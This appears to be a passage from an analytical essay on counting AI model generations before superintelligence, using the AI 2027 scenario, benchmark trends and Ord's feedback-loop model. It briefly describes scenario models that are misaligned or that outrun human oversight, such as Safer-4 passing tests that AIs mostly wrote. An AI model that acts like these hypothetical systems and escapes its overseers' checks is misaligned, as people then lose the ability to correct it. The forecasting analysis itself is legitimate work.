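| Model | Date | Speedup of AI research | Who can follow its reasoning | State of its alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20-fold | Humans | Misaligned, but researchers can see how |
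| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Not given | Humans | Aligned by a new training method |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200-fold | Safer-2 | Good enough evidence to let it design its successor |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | Other AIs | Passes its tests, but AIs wrote most of them |

This branch has nine models from Agent-0 to superintelligence, three more than the racing branch, although superintelligence arrives only four months later (April 2028 instead of December 2027). Six models follow the Automated Coder, compared with three in the racing branch. The Safer models come two months apart on average, closer together than those in the racing branch.

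One of the extra generations, Safer-1, is less capable than Agent-4. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold Agent-4 could reach by October, because OpenBrain makes it reason in plain English. A count of record-setting models would leave Safer-1 out, yet most of what the researchers learn in the story comes from it. They try many training environments on it, read its reasoning to see which goals took hold, and use what they find to train Safer-2. The work goes quickly because AIs do nearly all of it. AI 2027 estimates that it would take hundreds of top human researchers many years.

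Even with the extra models, human researchers can't keep up with Safer-4, the last in the series, and if they made a mistake earlier, they won't find out until it is too late. The authors wrote this ending to show the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, but they say they don't recommend it.

### How the scenario has held up

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the real world takes four months to cover three months of the story. The project's earlier *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had put the pace at about 65%. It compared the scenario with reality on benchmark scores, coding time horizons, company revenue and valuation, computing power, and how much AI speeds up software research.

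The results varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or 19%. For the August grading, the forecasters dropped the old benchmark predictions and those about computing power in late 2025. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but some of the rise from 65% may come from grading a different set of predictions.

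They also began to estimate the research speedup separately for public and internal models. The speedup was well behind the other measures, partly because they now think AI was helping less at the start of 2025 than they had assumed.

The forecasters' biggest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which did not rise in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They suspect they picked the wrong survey. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", also did badly. There is no sign that the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects, and the forecasters doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has the protection against criminal hackers and insiders that OpenBrain has by then in the scenario. They found the early-2026 chapter on coding automation very accurate. Chinese models were about four months behind the American ones, close to the predicted six.

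If the pace stays at 75%, the forecasters expect the Automated Coder in mid-2027. A rough check gives a similar date. January 2027 is 21 months after the scenario's publication, and dividing 21 by 0.75 gives 28 months, or August 2027. The same calculation at a 60% pace gives March 2028. Mid-2027 is 6.8 months after December 6, 2026, which is enough time for about one new base model or three releases at the standard spacings. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his own median for the Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it.

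The same stretching puts Agent-3 in October 2027, Agent-4 in June 2028 and Agent-5 in September 2028. Today corresponds to July 2026 in the story (20 months × 0.75 = 15 months after April 2025), when OpenBrain has Agent-1 and is training Agent-2. So four numbered models remain before superintelligence in the racing branch, and a slower pace changes their dates but not their number. For comparison, at one every 6 months, 3.6 base models would arrive by September 2028.

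The later dates are probably too early if progress needs ever more computing power and staff. In February, the forecasters estimated that at a 65% pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and the workforce, the estimate moved to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

### Which real model is Agent-1?

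Agent-0 fairly closely resembles the agents of mid-2025. In the scenario, users ask an assistant to order a burrito, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. Agent-1's work is closest to that of the coding agents of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The 1.7-fold estimate for Anthropic in November is close to that, though it covers AI progress as a whole.

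Agent-2 has a partial counterpart in Claude Mythos Preview. In February, a reader of the AI Futures Project's grading objected that OpenBrain seemed to use its best models privately for at least four months, while real companies released theirs after about one month. Anthropic later used Mythos privately for months, which was closer to the story. But the public eventually got a model of that kind, and Mythos has not been shown to match Agent-2 as a researcher.

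The scenario's models differ from real ones in the computing power used to train them. Agent-0 takes 10^27 operations to train, and Agent-1 takes four times as many. By Kaplan's figure, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of Agent-0's compute, yet the best models are roughly as capable as Agent-1. AI 2027 predicted that larger training runs would produce gains that have instead come from better methods.

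The numbers of releases also don't match. OpenAI has released ten top models since the scenario came out, from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the scenario's OpenBrain releases three by the end of 2026. The numbers of base models are closer, since OpenBrain finishes two in that time and there is good evidence that OpenAI has at least two. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably all built on one base model, though this is a guess from outside OpenAI. So a numbered agent before 2027 is best read as a base model with several unnamed releases built on it.

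Finally, in the scenario, OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. In February the forecasters estimated the real lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. An outside researcher therefore gets comparable models from several companies, while in the scenario only one company matters.

### One story, not an average

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then threw it out and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This process is good at catching contradictions, because a scenario writer has to say who trains Agent-4, on what hardware, and who checks it, while a forecaster can give a date without explaining what happens on the way. The scenario therefore includes details that a date leaves out, such as three dangerous models built on one base model.

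AI 2027 is set in its authors' most likely year, not their median, so the number of generations it contains is not an average forecast. The authors also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. Those events could therefore take anywhere from 2.4 months to five years, or 0.4 to 10 generations at one base model every six months.

The number of agents is partly a storytelling choice. Agent-3 gets a new name when two breakthroughs arrive: a way for the model to reason in internal vectors instead of text, and a better way to train it on its own most careful work. The daily changes to Agent-2 get no names, although together they might add up to as large an improvement. The authors write that "finishes training" has become a misnomer by Agent-1. They could have told the same story with four agents or ten, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote their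 material to make it more engaging, would have had good reason to prefer fewer. The total of six is therefore weak evidence for the number of models in any real path to superintelligence. The pattern of gaps between agents is better evidence, because it follows from the authors' assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

### Slower and differently shaped futures

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is subtitled *Plan A* and describes what its authors think should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

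Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 could add 20 model generations or none. Counting from December 6, 2026 to the middle of each year, 7 base models would arrive by 2030 and 27 by 2040 at the standard 6-month interval. With 27 models, each step would be about a quarter of the size. If the slowdown instead spread the same 7 steps over the longer period, the models would arrive about 23 months apart, and researchers would have nearly four times as long with each one. A treaty that limited only the date of superintelligence would let developers choose between these two schedules.

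Vintage Data's *A Realistic AI Timeline* dismisses the idea of ever larger models with ever more impressive abilities as "GPT-3 steampunk", and argues that pretraining as we know it is ending. In its scenario, reinforcement learning and other later training take over, and the first successful agents are fairly small models. Important generations could then keep coming with almost no new base models. o1 and o3 fit this pattern, but the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026 does not. The scenario also differs less from *AI 2027* than it seems to, since OpenBrain stops large pretraining runs in 2027 there too.

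*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios rather than one. They differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In the gradual scenarios, progress toward general-purpose agents levels off and companies build narrower systems for particular uses. Developers could then release a new model every two months for decades without reaching AGI, so a count of remaining generations would have no end point.

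## Does AI progress come in separate generations at all?

Counting generations makes sense only if AI progress comes in steps. If it comes as steady, small improvements, a forecaster can still give a date, but the number of generations before that date depends on where someone chooses to end one generation and start the next. There is good evidence for both views.

### Evidence for steps

Most improvements reach a model only through training. In March, a researcher may find a better way to pretrain models, but the company gains nothing until it trains one that way. The new model then includes everything the company's researchers discovered in the meantime.

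Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, a level the line would not reach until about five months later, in September (5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years).

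The jump looked bigger to the company's employees, who had the model from February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. The trend line was 1.6 points lower on February 24 than at the announcement. If the model was already as capable then, it was about 7.4 points, or six and a half months, ahead of the trend.

Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the same line. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend because it was a larger model and could use its extra size. On this view, Anthropic had two series of models, and the larger one started higher. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, so the jump wasn't a sign of self-improvement.

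The smaller models caught up in about three and a half months. In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1 points and Mythos 5 at 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line. Its successor, Opus 5.5, may have made an even larger jump, since Kaplan puts it at 177.4. But Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, so scores from July and December may not be fully comparable.

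Particular abilities can jump while general scores rise modestly. Opus 5 was released two months after Opus 4.8 and scored 3.9 points higher on the public Epoch Capabilities Index, about three months' progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to write working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times and Opus 5 succeeded 131 times, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity. A safety team relying on the general index would have prepared for a much smaller change. Some of the contrast may come from the test, because success rates can rise quickly once a model is nearly good enough.

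An internal-only model that Anthropic described in August also had uneven abilities. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored just 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. But it did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that the company gave it few general skills because it was meant for internal work. Whether this model was a large step depends on what one measures, and Lewis argues that no scale settles such questions.

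### Evidence for continuous progress

Developers also improve models between pretraining runs. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3, a gain of 22 AECI points, with almost no change in pretraining loss. A company can usually run reinforcement learning for another week and get a slightly better model, so it decides where one version ends. Anthropic's staff see more versions than the public does. The charts that 机器之心 describes include three unreleased Claude models, from August, September and November. Agent-2, an extreme case in *AI 2027*, gets new weights every day. A better harness can also make an unchanged model more useful at any time.

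Progress across the industry looks even smoother because rival companies release their models on different dates. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 on Epoch AI's index in June, only half a point above the trend for the best models from all companies and 0.77 points above the previous record, held by GPT-5.5 Pro. The gain over Anthropic's own public models was larger. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier, by 4.75 points.

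The next table compares how much Anthropic's best public model improved with how much it would have improved at a steady 14 points a year.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Actual gain | Gain at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 149.97 | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 154.98 | 5.01 | 2.80 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 155.93 | 0.95 | 2.68 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 157.73 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
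| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.48 | 4.75 | 0.46 |

Two gains are much larger than steady progress would produce, and one is much smaller. Measurement error could explain part of this, since the 90% intervals for the last four scores extend roughly 2 to 3 points either way.

Staggered releases alone can make large steps look like a smooth trend. Suppose three companies take turns releasing a model every two months, so each company releases one every six months. If each model scores 2 points higher than the one released before it, the best publicly available score rises in almost a straight line, even though each company's own models improve by 6 points at a time.

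### What a trend can show

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up, using four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning puzzles in WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers tried eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the earlier models, used it to predict the scores of models released over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. A curve that fit only the old data would do badly on this test. They also repeated the test with scores filled in for every day between releases, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

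Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictor for the other three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so the tests can't determine the growth rate. The WeirdML result is weak evidence against a speedup, because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

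The newer trend lines that Epoch AI fitted in September show the size of the initial jump. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year, so the whole industry appears to have taken at least one substantial step. The step wasn't entirely distinct, since companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at around that time. An earlier Epoch AI test also dated the start of the speedup to April 2024, five months before those models came out.

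These tests would not have found a regular series of steps, because none of the eight curves is a staircase and only the pair of lines allows even one sudden jump. A smooth trend across many companies is good evidence that no single release has put the industry years ahead, but it reveals very little about the steps inside one company.

Small steps would be hard to detect in any case. Since September 2024, the typical record-setting model has beaten the previous record by 2.2 points, while the 90% interval around a recent top score extends about 3 points either way. At the standard spacings, a new base model's gain of about 7 points is large enough to detect, but a new release's gain of 2 or 3 points usually isn't.

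### Trips around the feedback loop

So far, people have done most of the work of building each new model. If AI takes over this work, each generation could bring a much larger improvement, take much less time, or both. Economists often model this as a smooth process in which the speed of improvement at each moment depends on the AI's capability at that moment. Ord (2026) objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an AI has to finish an improvement before it can benefit from it, and therefore models self-improvement as a series of trips around a feedback loop.

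Let Aₙ be the AI's capability after n trips, and let f(Aₙ) be the amount that the next trip adds. Then:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

This equation contains no dates. To add them, Ord defines the generation time, Tₙ, as the time the nth trip takes, so the first n trips take T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ. Capability on a given date therefore depends on how many trips have been completed by then and how much each one adds.

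The more familiar doubling time combines the two:

doubling time = Tₙ ÷ log₂(Aₙ ÷ Aₙ₋₁)

If one generation takes 6 months and makes the AI four times as capable, the doubling time is 3 months. If the next generation also takes 6 months but makes the AI 16 times as capable, the doubling time falls to 1.5 months. Progress is then twice as fast, but there are still two generations a year. A forecaster who sees METR's doubling time shrink therefore can't conclude that more generations will fit before a milestone, because each generation may be a bigger jump. Ord counts bigger jumps between releases among the dangers of self-improvement, because they would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

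Generation time can also differ from the time between models. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model and starts a new one every three months. It finishes a model every three months, but a model can help from the start only with those begun after it is finished. In two years, the company finishes eight models but completes the loop only four times. Some of Ord's loops, such as improvements to a harness, don't produce a new model.

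### How a date can contain infinitely many generations

Ord takes an extreme example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster. Each time they double computing speed, they also double their own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the rest follow like this:

| Generation | Time it takes | When it is finished |
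|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | Year 3 |
| 3 | 6 months | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 months | Year 3.75 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1.4 days before the end of year 4 |

Three generations are finished by year 3.5, and infinitely many by year 4. The earlier formula for changing spacing gives the same limit, because with a first step of 2 years and a ratio of 0.5, the steps add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 years. A forecast that puts the milestone exactly at year 4 therefore can't be converted into a finite number of generations. Moving the forecast one month earlier gives a count of five.

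Even if each generation is shorter than the last, only finitely many may fit before any given date. For example, if the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. The counts still become absurdly large, with 82 generations by year 5 and 12,366 by year 10. Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the total time for all generations is finite and the gains add up without limit. This can't happen if every generation takes at least some minimum time, even if the gains per generation are enormous.

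### A minimum time per step

Ord thinks such a minimum almost certainly exists. Some feedback loops, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, take decades. Improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but the harness is only a small part of its capability, and without changes to the model the AI would soon run out of useful improvements to the harness. AI might greatly shorten all of these loops, but each still seems to need some time for building, training or testing.

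If each generation takes some minimum time, Solomonoff's count is finite, but it depends heavily on that minimum. With a minimum of one month, six generations are finished by year 4 and 18 by year 5. With a minimum of one day, 11 are finished by year 4 and 376 by year 5. Ord doesn't estimate the minimum, so the argument rules out an infinite count but doesn't provide a usable number.

If each trip improves the AI by the same proportion, Ord expects progress to speed up while the trips get shorter, then continue at a fast but constant exponential rate once they can't get any shorter. He expects it to level off eventually as improvements run out.

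The AI Futures Project added a delay of this kind to its forecasting model in August, when it began simulating the leading company's training run. Retraining time matters most during takeoff, when AIs may be finding better algorithms very quickly. The change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also let the group estimate the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

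### If transformative AI needs a different kind of system

Some researchers doubt that today's models will lead to transformative AI at all. Ord argues that recent progress has depended heavily on reinforcement learning in tasks where a computer can check the answer. Even with unlimited effective compute, current architectures and training environments might stop improving at tasks that no program can grade. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, could rise to infinity, and the model might still lack creativity, or the ability to keep learning on the job or to learn from a few examples.

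The trends partly support this view. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

If the doubters are right, most existing counts of remaining generations are counts of the wrong thing. Suppose companies build eight more generations of language models, then switch to a new kind of system whose third version reaches the milestone. That makes eleven generations, but alignment researchers get to study only two of the relevant kind before the milestone. Byrnes, who works on the threat from brain-like AI, would presumably care about those two.

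Pachocki offers the best reply, arguing that AI's seemingly separate techniques mostly harness intelligence from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. Predicting data well is equivalent to compressing it, and in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki calls progress on compression "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge". Better pretraining might therefore supply the missing abilities without a new kind of system. The recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss also suggests that this source of progress isn't exhausted.

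However, Pachocki can't say which abilities will come next, so his reply doesn't show that they will include continual learning or creativity. It does little more than make an early plateau less likely.

The dispute matters less for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, because these milestones are defined by what AI can do for an AI company. Language models might reach both even if they could never do every kind of intellectual work, and might then invent the different system themselves. In that case, counting generations of language models up to those milestones would still be useful. The dispute matters much more for counts to AGI or TED-AI, because a change of system could come before either.

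### Generations, months or capability steps

Counting generations works best for one company's new base models, or its large rounds of reinforcement learning, over the next year or two. At the standard spacing, these steps are big enough to measure and far enough apart for a safety team to plan around each one. Further ahead, the count depends on how much AI shortens the development cycle and whether companies are still building the same kind of system.

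Months are a more useful unit than generations once models arrive faster than people can test them, as with Agent-2's daily updates. In Solomonoff's four years, a team that needs three months for each thorough test could finish 16 tests, however many generations there were. More staff or automated testing could raise that number.

Someone who wants to know whether a safety method will still work on the next model should look at the size of the step in the relevant ability. A team worried about hacking, for example, could look at the Firefox results. Capability steps are also the better unit when a company keeps improving one base model.

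Better data would make all three measures more reliable. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Forecasters could then replace the assumed six-month spacing with a measured figure and notice early if the time per step began to fall.
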